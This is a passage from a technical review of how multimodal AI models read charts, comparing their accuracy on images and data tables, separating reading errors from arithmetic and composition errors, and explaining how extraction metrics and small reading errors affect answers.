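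*Do Multimodal Models Decide Consistently on Equivalent Optical Spectra?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) uses plots that more closely resemble ordinary line charts. An optical spectrum records how much light a material transmits or absorbs at each wavelength. The silicon spectra have just 29 points each, and a second set covers gold nanoparticles. Each spectrum appeared as four tables and two plots with labelled axes. One table and one plot used photon energy, which falls as wavelength rises, and the rest used wavelength.

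The multiple-choice questions asked, for example, which band of wavelengths contained the lowest point, or which of two spectra had its dip at a longer wavelength. A simple program that read the tables answered every question correctly, so the tables contained enough information to answer them. The models included OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in three configurations: with no reasoning, with a low level of reasoning, and through a service that returns a choice with probabilities.

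| Model | Silicon, tables | Silicon, plots | Gold, tables | Gold, plots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 74% | 60% | 86% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Luna, low reasoning | 95% | 93% | 97% | 96% |
| GPT-6 Luna, decision service | 65% | 70% | 82% | 80% |
| d3-nano | 56% | 60% | 64% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 40% | 46% | 44% | 58% |

Without reasoning, GPT-6 Luna had a gap of 14 points on silicon and 12 on gold. A low level of reasoning cut the gap to 2 points on silicon and 1 on gold. Reasoning raised the table scores too, but on silicon it added 33 points to the plot score and only 21 to the table score. Some narrowing is unavoidable when both scores approach 100%.

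The averages also combine the effects of format and units. When Wang and colleagues compared only the wavelength plot with the table in nanometres, the model without reasoning scored 10 points lower on the plot for silicon and 2 points lower for gold, and the difference for gold was within the range of chance. With photon energy, it scored about 15 points lower on the plot than on the table for silicon and 13 points lower for gold. So nearly all of this model's gap on gold appeared with the photon-energy plot, whose axis ran the other way.

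The two small models, d3-nano and Qwen3.5-2B (about 2 billion parameters each), did better from plots than from tables on silicon. This is poor evidence that they read plots well, because both tended to choose whichever spectrum came first. The tendency was stronger in the decision service, which picked the first spectrum in 82% of the comparisons from silicon tables, although that spectrum was correct in only half of them. Its advantage on plots may partly reflect a weaker tendency to pick the first spectrum there.

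One large gap between tables and plots remained even with reasoning. Wang and colleagues removed the middle of a silicon spectrum, including the true dip, so the correct answer was that the remaining data could not settle the question. GPT-6 Luna with low reasoning gave that answer for all 16 of the tables in nanometres but for at most 19% of the plots, which showed the missing part as a break in the line. It also failed on every photon-energy table, so the image was not the only obstacle.

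These plots are true line charts, strictly paired with the tables, but the questions require only coarse reading. In the comparisons between silicon spectra, the two dips were at least 40 nanometres apart on a 280-nanometre axis, a seventh of its length. A gap of 1 or 2 points on such questions does not show that the model could tell a bar of 48 from a bar of 52.

### Frontier models in late 2026

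Guo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *ChemArgus*, compared images with text on more recent and larger models. The benchmark consists of competition-level chemistry problems, each with at least one image, and the score is the share of marks that a model earns. In the text condition, a description of each image replaces it. These are the scores when the models answered whole problems in one pass:

| Model | Image | Text description | Text minus image |
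|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8 | 61.5 | 7.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 27.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 29.3 | 36.0 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.2 | 29.8 | 6.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 33.8 | 33.4 | −0.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 27.3 | 26.2 | −1.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 48.5 | 46.5 | −2.0 |

Four of the seven models did better from text by 6.5 to 7.7 points, while the other three did slightly better from images. The small advantages are not stable. When Gemini 3.8 Flash answered the parts of each problem in order, carrying its own answers forward, it did better from text by 0.4 points. Claude Opus 5 also changed direction, scoring 64.9 from images and 61.7 from text when it received the correct result of the previous step.

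ChemArgus is only loosely a test of charts, because its problems require reading molecular structures as well as data, and its scores combine every kind of figure. Its text versions also differ from data tables. They set out what a competent reader would extract from the image, so they may already include some of the interpretation that a table would leave to the model. The source of the text also affects scores. When Claude Opus 5 relied on a smaller vision model, Qwen3-VL, to turn the images into text, its whole-problem score fell to 46.2, below its score from the images themselves. The results show that some frontier models still lose marks by working from images, but the 7.7-point difference does not measure the gap between charts and data tables.

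No published study seems to have given Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 the same questions with a chart and with its gold table. In the closest study, *ChartGalaxy++* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested slightly older models on 1,266 questions about 1,000 infographics, which combine charts with pictures and text. The models received only the image in one condition, and in another they also received a scene graph, a structured text that lists the labels, numbers and shapes in the image and shows how they belong together.

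GPT-6 Astra scored 95.9% from the image alone and 97.6% when the scene graph was added as text. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 81.4% to 91.6%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash only from 90.0% to 90.6%. The scene graph prompt also told the models how to work through the question. With similar instructions but no scene graph, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1%, so the scene graph accounted for 6.5 points of its 10.2-point gain.

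The image was present throughout, so this is not a paired comparison, but the scores do limit how much a table could help. A model that answers 95.9% of the questions from the image can gain at most 4.1 points from any table. For GPT-5.6 Sol the limit is 18.6 points. GPT-6 Astra's score may be slightly too high because that model generated most of the questions from 200 that people had written, although three of the researchers checked each one.

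Li and colleagues also tested an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, adding the parts of the scene graph one at a time. Its accuracy rose by 10 points, from 76.9% to 86.9%, and 5.4 of those points came from the text that contained digits. The same digits were already visible in the image, so the model was still losing accuracy on numbers it only had to read and match to the right element.

On an easier test, models have even less room to improve when given the data table. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) includes a quiz on images of charts and tables. Claude Fable 5 correctly answered all of the one-step questions and 95.6% of the two-step questions, and most of the other models also scored 100% on the one-step questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.6% on one-step questions and 92.6% on two-step questions. The two-step questions also begin with reading a value, so its low score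 on the one-step questions probably has some cause other than misreading.

Scores this high leave the best models little to gain from a table when the image is clear and the question is simple. The gain could be larger on charts without printed values.

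## How can reading errors be separated from arithmetic and comparison errors?

If a model says that bars A and B in the four-bar chart differ by 6 instead of 4, it may have misread the bars or subtracted incorrectly. Wang and colleagues built questions from pairs of values in ChartQA's tables and asked the same model each question in three forms to separate these kinds of error.

### Extract, Solve and Direct

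In Extract, the model receives the chart and the full question but reports only the two values the question is about. In Solve, it receives the question and the two correct values as text, without the chart, and answers the question. In Direct, it answers from the chart, as in ordinary chart question answering. For a question about the difference between A and B, the correct replies are "52, 48" in Extract and "4" in both Solve and Direct.

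Only wrong answers in Direct need a diagnosis. If the model also fails Extract, the error is an extraction failure, regardless of the result in Solve. If it passes Extract but fails Solve, the error is a solving failure. If it passes both, the error is a composition failure, meaning the model can read the values and do the calculation separately but not together. Press and colleagues earlier found a similar pattern in text-only language models, which could answer the parts of a question but not the whole.

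| Extract | Solve | Direct | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53, 47 | 4 | 6 | Extraction failure |
| 52, 48 | 6 | 6 | Solving failure |
| 52, 48 | 4 | 6 | Composition failure |
| 53, 47 | 4 | 4 | None, since Direct is correct |

Two ratios show how common composition failures are:

composition failure share = composition failures / wrong answers in Direct

composition failure rate = composition failures / questions that pass both Extract and Solve

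The four bars form six pairs, and asking for a comparison, a difference and a sum of each pair gives 18 questions. Suppose a model gets 6 wrong in Direct, with 2 extraction failures, 1 solving failure and 3 composition failures. The share of errors that are composition failures is 3/6, or 50%. If the model showed both of the skills needed by passing Extract and Solve on 12 of the 18 questions, its rate of composition failure on those questions is 3/12, or 25%.

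### Results for four open models

Wang and colleagues took one pair of values from each of 359 bar, line and pie charts in ChartQA. For each pair, they asked for a comparison, a difference and a sum, which gave 1,077 questions. They tested four open models, all small by current standards.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Molmo2-O-7B | InternVL3.5-8B | MiniCPM-V 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract accuracy | 81.1% | 75.5% | 90.3% | 77.2% |
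| Solve accuracy | 86.8% | 94.3% | 97.6% | 98.1% |
| Direct accuracy | 63.5% | 58.0% | 66.6% | 61.6% |
| Wrong answers in Direct | 393 | 452 | 360 | 414 |
| Extraction failures | 144 | 146 | 76 | 168 |
| Solving failures | 91 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Composition failures | 158 | 296 | 272 | 234 |
| Composition failure share | 40.2% | 65.5% | 75.6% | 56.5% |
| Composition failure rate | 20.5% | 38.2% | 28.7% | 28.8% |

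Composition failures were the largest group for every model. InternVL passed both Extract and Solve on 948 questions (88%), but answered only two thirds of the questions correctly in Direct. Extraction failures ranged from 21% of errors for InternVL to 41% for MiniCPM. Solving failures were rare except in Qwen, where they made up 23% of errors.

The study breaks down Qwen's and Molmo's results by operation, which helps explain Qwen's solving failures. Molmo's composition failure rate was 24.8% on comparisons, 43.1% on differences and 45.4% on sums, so it had more trouble with arithmetic than with comparison. Qwen showed the opposite pattern, with rates of 26.4% on comparisons, 19.9% on differences and 17.1% on sums. The published shares and counts imply that in Direct, Molmo got 80 of the 359 comparisons wrong, along with 179 differences and 193 sums. Qwen got 105 differences and 105 sums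 wrong but 183 comparisons, so it did about as well as chance on comparisons, which should be the easiest kind of question.

Qwen seems to have had the same trouble with comparisons when it was given the numbers without the chart. All three questions about a chart use the same two values, so Extract should succeed about equally often for each operation. Yet Qwen passed both Extract and Solve on about 201 comparisons, against 276 differences and 293 sums. Most of its solving failures were therefore probably comparisons between two typed numbers. Models had to answer comparison questions with "first", "second" or "equal". A model that can subtract 48 from 52 can presumably identify the larger number, so the required form of the reply may have caused more of these errors than the comparison itself.

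Wang and colleagues also tested harder questions that combined three chart values, such as adding two and subtracting the third. Qwen passed both Extract and Solve on only 26 of 291 such questions, and failed 25 of those 26 in Direct. Its composition failure rate was 96.2%, but its composition failure share was only 9.2%, so a high rate does not mean that composition is the main source of error. Most of Qwen's errors were on questions where it had already failed Extract or Solve.

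### How far the diagnoses can be trusted

Solve is easier than answering from a gold table because the model receives only the two values it needs and doesn't have to find them among other rows and columns. The four models scored 23 to 37 points higher in Solve than in Direct. On the same questions, they would probably gain less from having the table instead of the chart, since they would sometimes pick the wrong cell.

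Extraction requires the model to find the right marks as well as judge their heights, so an extraction failure can mean that the model read a bar's height accurately but chose the wrong bar.

Extract also requires exact values. It ignores commas, percent signs and trailing zeros, but a model that reads bar B as 47 fails, even though relaxed accuracy would accept that value. Scores of 75% or more under this rule are plausible only because most ChartQA charts print their values. The results therefore mainly measure how well models find the right printed numbers, and provide little evidence of how well they estimate values on unlabelled charts. On those charts, an exact-match Extract test would count almost every error as an extraction failure.

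Exact matching can understate or overstate composition failures. A model that misreads A and B as 53 and 47 still has them in the right order. If it answers "B" in Direct when asked which is greater, the misreading cannot explain the mistake, but the scheme still records an extraction failure. A model that passes Extract and Solve but then gives A plus B as 101 has a composition failure under exact match, even though relaxed accuracy would count the answer as correct.

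A model can also fail Extract or Solve and still answer correctly in Direct. Molmo did so on 147 questions, nearly a quarter of those it got right. Lucky guesses at comparisons could account for some of these. Others may have failed Extract only because the two values had to appear in the order the question names them. Molmo gave the right values in reverse order for 31 sums and differences, where the order doesn't affect the answer. When Wang and colleagues accepted reversed pairs, Molmo's composition failure rate fell only from 38.2% to 37.6%.

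The results were also similar under other changes to the procedure. Accepting correct answers in the wrong format lowered Molmo's rate to 34.0%, and two rewordings of the instructions gave 34.5% and 30.2%. MiniCPM's rate stayed between 27.6% and 28.8% throughout. Wang and colleagues also repeated Solve with the chart present to check whether the image disrupted the calculation. Accuracy fell only from 86.8% to 85.4% for Qwen and from 94.3% to 92.1% for Molmo.

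None of these checks shows which values the model read when it failed in Direct. Reporting two numbers is a different task from adding them, so a model that correctly reads 52 and 48 in Extract may still misread one of them in Direct. "Composition failure" includes both this kind of misreading and a correct reading followed by a bad calculation. Distinguishing the two requires evidence from the model's internal activations.

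*ChartProbe* (Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026) uses the code that drew each chart to generate separate questions about perception (which bar is tallest), grounding (which bar belongs to a given name) and simple reasoning (a sum, a difference or a ranking). But the reasoning questions also require reading the chart, so a model can fail them by misreading it. Qwen3.5-9B scored 11.8% on the reasoning questions for pie charts. After training on perception and grounding questions about bar charts, it scored 64.9%, about the same as after training on reasoning questions.

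Misreading may therefore explain much of the apparent weakness in calculation. However, the untrained model scored only 15.2% on perception questions about bar charts, although many of those questions have few possible answers, so part of the gain may have come from learning how to phrase a reply. Solve avoids misreading by removing the image. *Lost in Perception* (2026) does much the same for physics and geometry problems by replacing the picture with a correct description.

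### When the model may write before answering

In Direct, Wang and colleagues told the models not to explain their reasoning or report intermediate values. A model had to go from the chart to "4" without first writing "52" and "48". Whatever a model writes becomes part of its input for the next words, so writing the values down would have made the second half of the task similar to Solve.

One experiment comes close to testing this. Wang and colleagues told the models to identify the two values first and then use them, but to write only the answer. Accuracy fell for all four models, from 63.5% to 59.1% for Qwen, 58.0% to 53.4% for Molmo, 61.6% to 53.9% for MiniCPM and 66.6% to 11.6% for InternVL. InternVL's drop was mostly due to formatting, since 849 of its 1,077 replies broke the rules for an answer. With a more lenient scorer, MiniCPM reached 62.7%, about a point above its original 61.6%.

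Telling a model to find the values first helped little or not at all when it could not write them down. In early trials, Wang and colleagues also asked for the values and the answer in one reply, but they dropped this method because of problems with format and length. They therefore have no clean score for this simplest remedy in an untrained model. Their other results suggest that it would help, because all four models did better when they wrote the values in one call and answered from them in another, and better still after training to write the values first.

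Other tests suggest that the benefit of written reasoning depends on the model. For ChartQAPro, Masry and colleagues compared immediate answers with answers after step-by-step reasoning:

| Model | Immediate answer | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46.9% | 53.7% |
| GPT-4o | 37.7% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 35.6% | 37.2% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 35.7% | 32.0% |
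| Phi 3.5 Vision | 24.7% | 15.2% |

All the commercial models gained accuracy, while several small open ones lost it. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but reasoning also closed most of the gap between tables and plots of spectra for the more recent GPT-6 Luna. The composition failure rates of 20% to 38% are for small models that have to answer immediately, so they are probably much too high for a current model that reasons first.

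### Errors sorted by hand

An older way to separate kinds of error is to read a sample of a model's wrong answers and label them. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this in *ChartMuseum* for a benchmark of 1,162 questions that researchers wrote about real charts. The questions avoid numerical estimates from unlabelled marks and often depend on something the reader can see, such as which of several lines rises most steeply. People scored 93.0% on a sample of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 63.0% on the test set.

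Tang and colleagues examined 50 errors each from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both wrote out their reasoning before answering. An error could have more than one label.

| Kind of error | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Picking out the right marks, for example by colour | 34% | 28% |
| Comparing sizes, heights or positions by eye | 28% | 26% |
| Following a line or arrow | 14% | 12% |
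| Reading a value or position on an axis | 6% | 28% |
| Choosing the wrong strategy | 16% | 2% |
| Reasoning in text | 6% | 2% |

The last row combines arithmetic errors with misread text and misunderstood questions, so arithmetic caused at most 3 of Claude's 50 errors and 1 of Gemini's. The sample left out questions that a model could answer almost entirely by reasoning in text, but this could have hidden few arithmetic errors. The two models got about 88% of those questions right, and the accuracy figures imply that those questions account for only about 4% of each model's errors.

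The strategy errors show that reading and comparison are not always separate steps. Claude sometimes tried to estimate exact values instead of comparing marks visually, or gave up because the values were not printed on the chart. In 3 of its 14 axis-reading errors, Gemini similarly misestimated the values of bars that it only needed to compare by eye.

For ChartQAPro, Masry and colleagues sorted 150 samples into failures of visual perception, instruction following and mathematical reasoning, but did not give percentages. Perception was the main problem for commercial models, especially on crowded charts and those without printed values. Open models also struggled with multi-step calculations, and when asked to solve a problem by writing a program, they often wrote code that would not run.

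*DataVista* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent benchmark, with 6,775 multiple-choice questions about 961 data videos, which present animated charts with narration. Xie and colleagues gave models 50 still frames from each video. They inspected 120 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors on versions with subtitles and classed 47.5% as perceptual errors, 42.5% as reasoning errors and 10% as failures to follow the question.

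Misread values or text made up 36.7% of the 120 errors. In one case, Gemini read Nintendo Wii sales of about 20 million consoles as 45 million. One error (0.8%) was purely arithmetic. Most of the reasoning errors, 37.5% of the total, were failures to judge whether a fact on a chart supported a particular claim. Questions that require this judgment are common in DataVista, but Wang and colleagues asked none like them.

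These samples are small, so the true share of arithmetic errors could be up to about 5% given 1 in 120, and from about 1% to 17% given 3 in 50. Even so, arithmetic errors were rare in both samples, and errors in finding or reading the marks were common.

### Why the two methods disagree

Someone who labels errors by hand relies on what the model wrote. Suppose bars A and B show 52 and 48, but the model writes that A is 53 and B is 47, so the difference is 6. The labeler will call this a reading error. If the same model reports 52 and 48 in Extract and 4 in Solve, the three tests will classify the error as a composition failure. Both diagnoses are reasonable, because the model misread the bars in that answer but can read them correctly when it has nothing else to do.

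Errors classified from written working are also rarely labeled as something like composition failure, because once the values are on the page, a mistake usually looks like either a wrong number or a wrong step. When a model gives only a final answer, such as "6", the cause can be identified only through separate tests.

Some answers contradict the model's own working. Xie and colleagues describe a case in which Qwen3-VL-32B correctly calculated that one country's GDP per person was about 20 times another's and noted that this matched option C, but then answered D. They group this with failures to follow instructions. If the model had passed Extract and Solve on the same question, Wang and colleagues would call the error a composition failure.

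The same mistake can also fall into different categories in different studies, so their percentages are not directly comparable. If a model misreads a number printed on a bar, the mistake is a text reasoning error in ChartMuseum, a perceptual error in DataVista and an extraction failure for Wang and colleagues. *ChartMind* (2025) uses four categories (value recognition, judgment, calculation and colour recognition), so matching a bar to the wrong legend colour is separate from misreading its value.

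Even when the error categories are fixed, the order in which a grader checks for errors affects the count in each category. *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic* (2026) examines a financial task in which the grader first checks the values a system reports, and checks the calculation only if it accepts them. A grader that wrongly accepts a bad value will usually record a calculation error instead of an extraction error. For one system's answers, the official grader found 47 fewer extraction errors and 37 more calculation errors than a stricter, rule-based grader.

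Wang and colleagues also check Extract first, so when a model fails both Extract and Solve, the error counts only as an extraction failure. Qwen made 38 such errors. Adding them to its 91 solving failures would raise the share of its errors involving a Solve failure from 23% to 33%. For the other three models, the share would rise by at most 3 percentage points.

The choice of questions also matters, because every question in the three-test study requires a comparison or a calculation, while many of DataVista's ask about evidence, narrative or design. Among 120 mistakes by Gemini 3.1 Pro, one was an arithmetic error, but its arithmetic error rate is unknown because nobody counted how many calculations it attempted. Error rates can be calculated for Extract and Solve because the number of questions in each is known. MiniCPM misread at least one value on 22.8% of the questions and miscalculated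 from correct values on 1.9%.

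## How accurately do models read values, and when does a small error matter?

The Extract test only counts failures, so if the correct value is 48, readings of 47 and 84 count as equally wrong. To measure how far off a model's readings are, researchers ask it to extract a chart's whole data table, which they compare with the correct one.

### Scoring an extracted table

An extracted table can list its rows in a different order from the correct one, leave some out, or attach a correct number to the wrong name. Relative Number Set Similarity (RNSS), the score that Masry and colleagues used for ChartQA, sidesteps the layout by comparing only the numbers. A program pairs each extracted number p with a correct number t, choosing the pairs that make the total distance as small as possible. The distance is the relative error, with a maximum of 1:

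D(p, t) = min(1, |p − t| / |t|)

For N extracted numbers and M correct ones, Berkane and colleagues calculate

RNSS = 1 − (total distance of the pairs + |N − M|) / max(N, M).

The |N − M| term counts each missing or extra number as a complete error.

A table with the right numbers under the wrong names gets a perfect RNSS. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *DEPLOT*, proposed a replacement, Relative Mapping Similarity (RMS), that takes the names into account. It treats each cell as a value with a key, which consists of the cell's row and column headings joined together. The program pairs extracted cells with correct cells by key, and each pair earns a credit of

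s = (1 − L) × (1 − D).

L is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one key into the other, divided by the length of the longer key. D is the relative error, as before. If L exceeds 0.5 or D exceeds 0.1, it counts as 1, so a value more than 10% off earns nothing. The final score combines two averages:

precision = total credit / N

recall = total credit / M

RMS F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

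(The formulas that Liu and colleagues printed subtract each average from 1, which would give a perfect table a score of zero. Berkane and colleagues print the form above.)

Suppose a model extracts a table from the four-bar chart, reads C badly and misses D altogether:

| Bar | Correct | Extracted | Relative error | Credit in RNSS | Credit in RMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | 53 | 1.9% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
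| B | 48 | 47 | 2.1% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| C | 30 | 36 | 20% | 0.80 | 0 |
| D | 71 | missing | – | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | 2.76 | 1.96 |

RNSS is 2.76/4, or 0.69. RMS precision is 1.96/3 = 0.65 and recall is 1.96/4 = 0.49, so RMS F1 is 0.56. Most of the difference comes from bar C, which was read as 36 instead of 30, because RNSS still gives that reading most of the credit.

The two scores differ more when a model mixes up names. If it swaps the values of C and D but gets everything else right, RNSS is still 1, while RMS F1 is 0.5. But swapping A and B hardly affects either score. A reading of 48 is 7.7% away from 52, and 52 is 8.3% away from 48, so both fall within the cut-off and RMS F1 is 0.96. Anyone who used that table to decide whether A is greater than B would get the wrong answer.

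Liu and colleagues compared both scores, RNSS and RMS F1, with human ratings. Six experienced language researchers rated 50 extracted tables from 1 to 5 on whether rows or columns were missing or extra, whether the labels and title were right, and whether the numbers were close to the true ones and in the right places. The Pearson correlation with the average rating was 0.46 for RNSS and 0.87 for RMS F1. The Spearman correlation, which compares only how the tables are ranked, was 0.84 for RNSS and 0.96 for RMS F1.

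RNSS put the tables in roughly the right order, but the gap between two tables' RNSS scores was a poor guide to how much better one table was. This may be because RNSS gives partial credit for very large errors. The study was small, and its raters judged the general quality of the tables rather than using them to answer questions. Its results support RMS F1 as a measure of extraction, but not as a substitute for question-answering accuracy.

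### Charts without printed values

Berkane and colleagues built WB-ChartExtract to test a method that extracts each chart several times and combines the results, but they also scored nine models on a single extraction. The dataset has 1,000 charts, each showing one World Bank indicator for two or three countries. A script drew them as line, area, grouped bar or stacked bar charts, using four plotting libraries and random fonts, colours, grids and line styles. The charts have about seven times as many data points as ChartQA's, on average, and none has printed value labels. These are the RMS F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 100:

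| Model | ChartQA | WB-ChartExtract |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2 | 87.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.7 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 91.4 | 52.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.8 | 51.3 |
| Seed 1.6 Flash | 81.6 | 35.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.1 | 30.4 |
| TinyChart | 95.2 | 28.6 |
| OneChart | 35.9 | 26.5 |
| DePlot | 88.3 | 23.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 were within 4 points of each other on ChartQA and almost 37 points apart on WB-ChartExtract. A good ChartQA score is therefore weak evidence that a model can read an unlabelled chart. TinyChart, which was trained on ChartQA's training charts, had the best score on ChartQA and one of the worst on WB-ChartExtract.

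Errors in ChartQA's gold tables lower every model's score, while the WB-ChartExtract tables match their charts exactly, so the new charts may have been harder for Gemini 2.5 Pro even though its two scores are nearly equal. Claude's drop of almost 27 points is not due to the removal of labels alone, because the new charts also have more points and more overlapping series. He and colleagues also drew the same 50 charts with and without labels, and that test is better evidence of the effect of removing them.

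RMS F1 also doesn't measure average reading error. A model that read every value 9% too high would score 91, but at 11% too high it would score 0. Berkane and colleagues also report the average relative error of the numbers for five of the models, including 10.6% for Qwen3-VL, 17.6% for Seed 1.6 Flash and 20.0% for Llama 4 Scout. These figures probably understate the errors, because the program ignored the labels and paired each number with a correct one close to it. None of the three closed frontier models has a published figure of this kind.

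The type of chart made a large difference:

| Chart type | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Llama 4 Scout | TinyChart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped bar | 95.2 | 67.9 | 48.4 | 54.2 |
| Stacked bar | 89.4 | 69.7 | 31.5 | 29.3 |
| Line | 87.7 | 38.5 | 28.1 | 18.3 |
| Area | 79.2 | 29.5 | 13.9 | 13.0 |

Part of the advantage of bars comes from the test's design. The script left some years out of the bar charts, so they show fewer values than the line and area charts. It is unclear how much lower GPT-5.1 would score on lines than on bars if both showed the same number of values.

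On ChartQA, pie charts were the hardest type for all three models with published results. GPT-5.1 scored 93.5 on vertical bars, 75.9 on lines and 51.4 on pies. Berkane and colleagues attribute the low pie scores to the difficulty of judging angles, but ChartQA charts usually print their values, so other causes probably contributed. For example, a pie chart has no axis title, so a model that has to invent a column heading may lose credit for a number it read correctly.

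Berkane and colleagues divided the lost credit on WB-ChartExtract into wrong values, wrong labels, missing points and extra points. Wrong labels accounted for at most 1.4% of the total in any model. For GPT-5.1, wrong values accounted for 22.8% and extra points for 10.1%, which leaves about 16% for missing points and wrong labels together. In the other four models they analysed, wrong values accounted for 19 to 40% and missing points for 22 to 42%. Berkane and colleagues conclude that precise reading is the main difficulty. That fits GPT-5.1, but the other four models lost about as much credit from missing points as from wrong values.

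### How a reading error carries into an answer

Whether an error of 2 or 3% matters depends on what the question does with the value. Let a and b be the correct values, and let δa and δb be the sizes of the errors in reading them. At worst, both errors push the answer in the same direction, and a sum or a difference is off by δa + δb. The relative error can therefore reach

(δa + δb) / (a + b) for a sum

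(δa + δb) / |a − b| for a difference.

Misreading two close values can throw off their sum and their difference by the same amount, but the percentage error is larger for the difference because it is a smaller number. Suppose A is 52 and B is 48, and a model misreads each by 2.5%, or 1.3 and 1.2 units. The sum is off by at most 2.5 in 100, or 2.5%. But if the model reads A as 53.3 and B as 46.8, it gives the difference as 6.5 instead of 4, an error of 62.5%.

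If a model reads two values, a and b, each with a relative error of at most r, their sum has a relative error of at most r and their difference has one of at most r × (a + b) / |a − b|. For A and B, that multiplier is 100/4, or 25, so a model must read each bar to within 0.2% to guarantee that A minus B is within the 5% that relaxed accuracy allows. On the 1,000 × 1,000 pixel image, 0.2% of a bar is about one pixel. For D minus C, the multiplier is 101/41, or about 2.5, so reading each bar to within 2% is enough.

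The worst case requires errors in opposite directions. A model that places the baseline 10 pixels too low reads both bars one unit too high, so it gets the difference right but its sum is two units too high. If the errors are independent, they will sometimes add up and sometimes cancel. The next table shows calculated rates of correct answers, assuming perfect arithmetic and independent, normally distributed reading errors with a standard deviation of 2.5% or 5% of each value.

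| Question | Correct with 2.5% errors | Correct with 5% errors |
|---|---|---|
| What is A plus B? | 99.5% | 84% |
| Is A greater than B? | 99% | 87% |
| What is the value of B? | 95% | 68% |
| What is D minus C? | 71% | 41% |
| What is A minus B? | 9% | 5% |

A model with the smaller errors would score very well on lookups, sums and comparisons but fail almost every question about the difference between A and B. With the gold table, it would get all five right.

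A comparison depends only on the order of the readings, so it can survive small errors, but two acceptable readings can still reverse that order. If a model reads A as 49.6 and B as 50.0, both are within 5% of the correct values, but B appears to be the taller bar. This can't happen while both relative errors stay below |a − b| / (a + b), where a and b are the correct values. That limit is 4% for A and B and about 41% for C and D. An error in reading the axis also doesn't matter if the model compares the bars by eye.

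Reading errors affect an average in the same way as a sum. For a ratio, the two relative errors roughly add up, so reading A as 53.3 and B as 46.8 makes A divided by B about 5% too high. The same readings have a much larger effect on the percentage by which A exceeds B, changing it from 8.3% to 13.9%. Counting the bars above 50 means comparing each one with 50, so an error of just over 4% in either A or B could change the count.

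Some charts require a subtraction even for a simple lookup. If B were stacked on top of A, its segment would run from 52 to 100, and a reader would have to find both edges and subtract. An error of 2.5% in each edge could make the value for B wrong by 3.8 units, or 7.9%, instead of 2.5%. This probably helps explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Scout and TinyChart all scored lower on stacked bars than on grouped ones, though GPT-5.1 scored slightly higher.

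The errors discussed so far are small, but a model that mistakes D for B reads 71 instead of 48, which makes even the sum 23% too high. In *CHAT BCG*, Singh, Balian and Martinelli (2024) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash on 31 charts from business presentations and found many errors of that size. On charts with printed values, the models gave exactly the right number 84% and 86% of the time. On unlabelled charts, their answers were off by an average of 55% and 53%. Singh and colleagues estimated that people would be off by 10 to 20%, but did not measure this.

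A few very bad charts raised those averages. The error on the median chart was about a third for both models, and it was below 10% on some line charts. In one case, GPT-4o mistook 2015 for 2009 and estimated the value for the wrong year. In another, both models gave the total height of a stacked bar, 50,000, when the question was about a segment worth 35,000. These are old models, and people read the correct values for the unlabelled charts off the images. Still, the examples show that an average error can combine slightly inaccurate readings with readings of the wrong mark.

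### Accuracy by type of question

If small reading errors cause much of the accuracy gap between tables and charts, the gap should be widest for differences and percentage changes between close values. It should be narrower for single values, and narrowest for sums, averages and comparisons between clearly unequal marks. To test this directly, models could be asked all these types of question about the same unlabelled charts and their gold tables. No published study seems to have done this, and the closest results only partly fit the prediction.

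The time-series results from TSRBench are consistent with the prediction, since GPT-5 did worse from charts only on calculations and not on recognising patterns, which seldom requires exact values. But in the three-part test on ChartQA, Molmo got slightly more sums wrong than differences. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because most of those charts print their values, and misreading a printed number does not put a model off by a few per cent the way misjudging a height does.

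*Beyond Single Plots* (Efat, Song and Tavanapong, 2026) reports accuracy by question type for nine models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its dataset, PolyChartQA, has 534 multi-chart figures from computer science papers. People wrote 519 of the questions. Some questions ask about structure (such as colours and labels), some ask for a value, and others require reasoning (such as a comparison, a total or a trend).

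On these questions, eight of the nine models did best on structure, worse on reasoning and worst on retrieving values. The three closed models scored 20 to 35 points lower on retrieval than on structure. Many comparisons and trends need only a rough reading, while retrieval requires the value itself, which may explain why it was harder than reasoning. The reasoning category combines comparisons with calculations, so it is unclear whether differences were harder than sums. There are also no gold tables, so some of the pattern may come from the questions rather than the charts.

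Larger mistakes were at least as common as imprecise readings. Efat and colleagues examined a third of the human-written questions that every model got wrong. Choosing the wrong line in a line chart caused 21 to 26% of the errors, misreading a value 15 to 26%, and looking at the wrong chart in the figure 15 to 21%.

A model that reads an isolated chart well may do much worse when the same chart is one panel of a figure. Efat and colleagues asked models 365 questions, each about a single chart, twice, once with only that chart and once with a composite image that also contained the other charts in its set. The closed models' accuracy was 27 to 37 points lower with the composite image. Some of the loss may be due to ambiguity, because the questions didn't specify which chart in the composite they were about.

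### Chart reading by newer models

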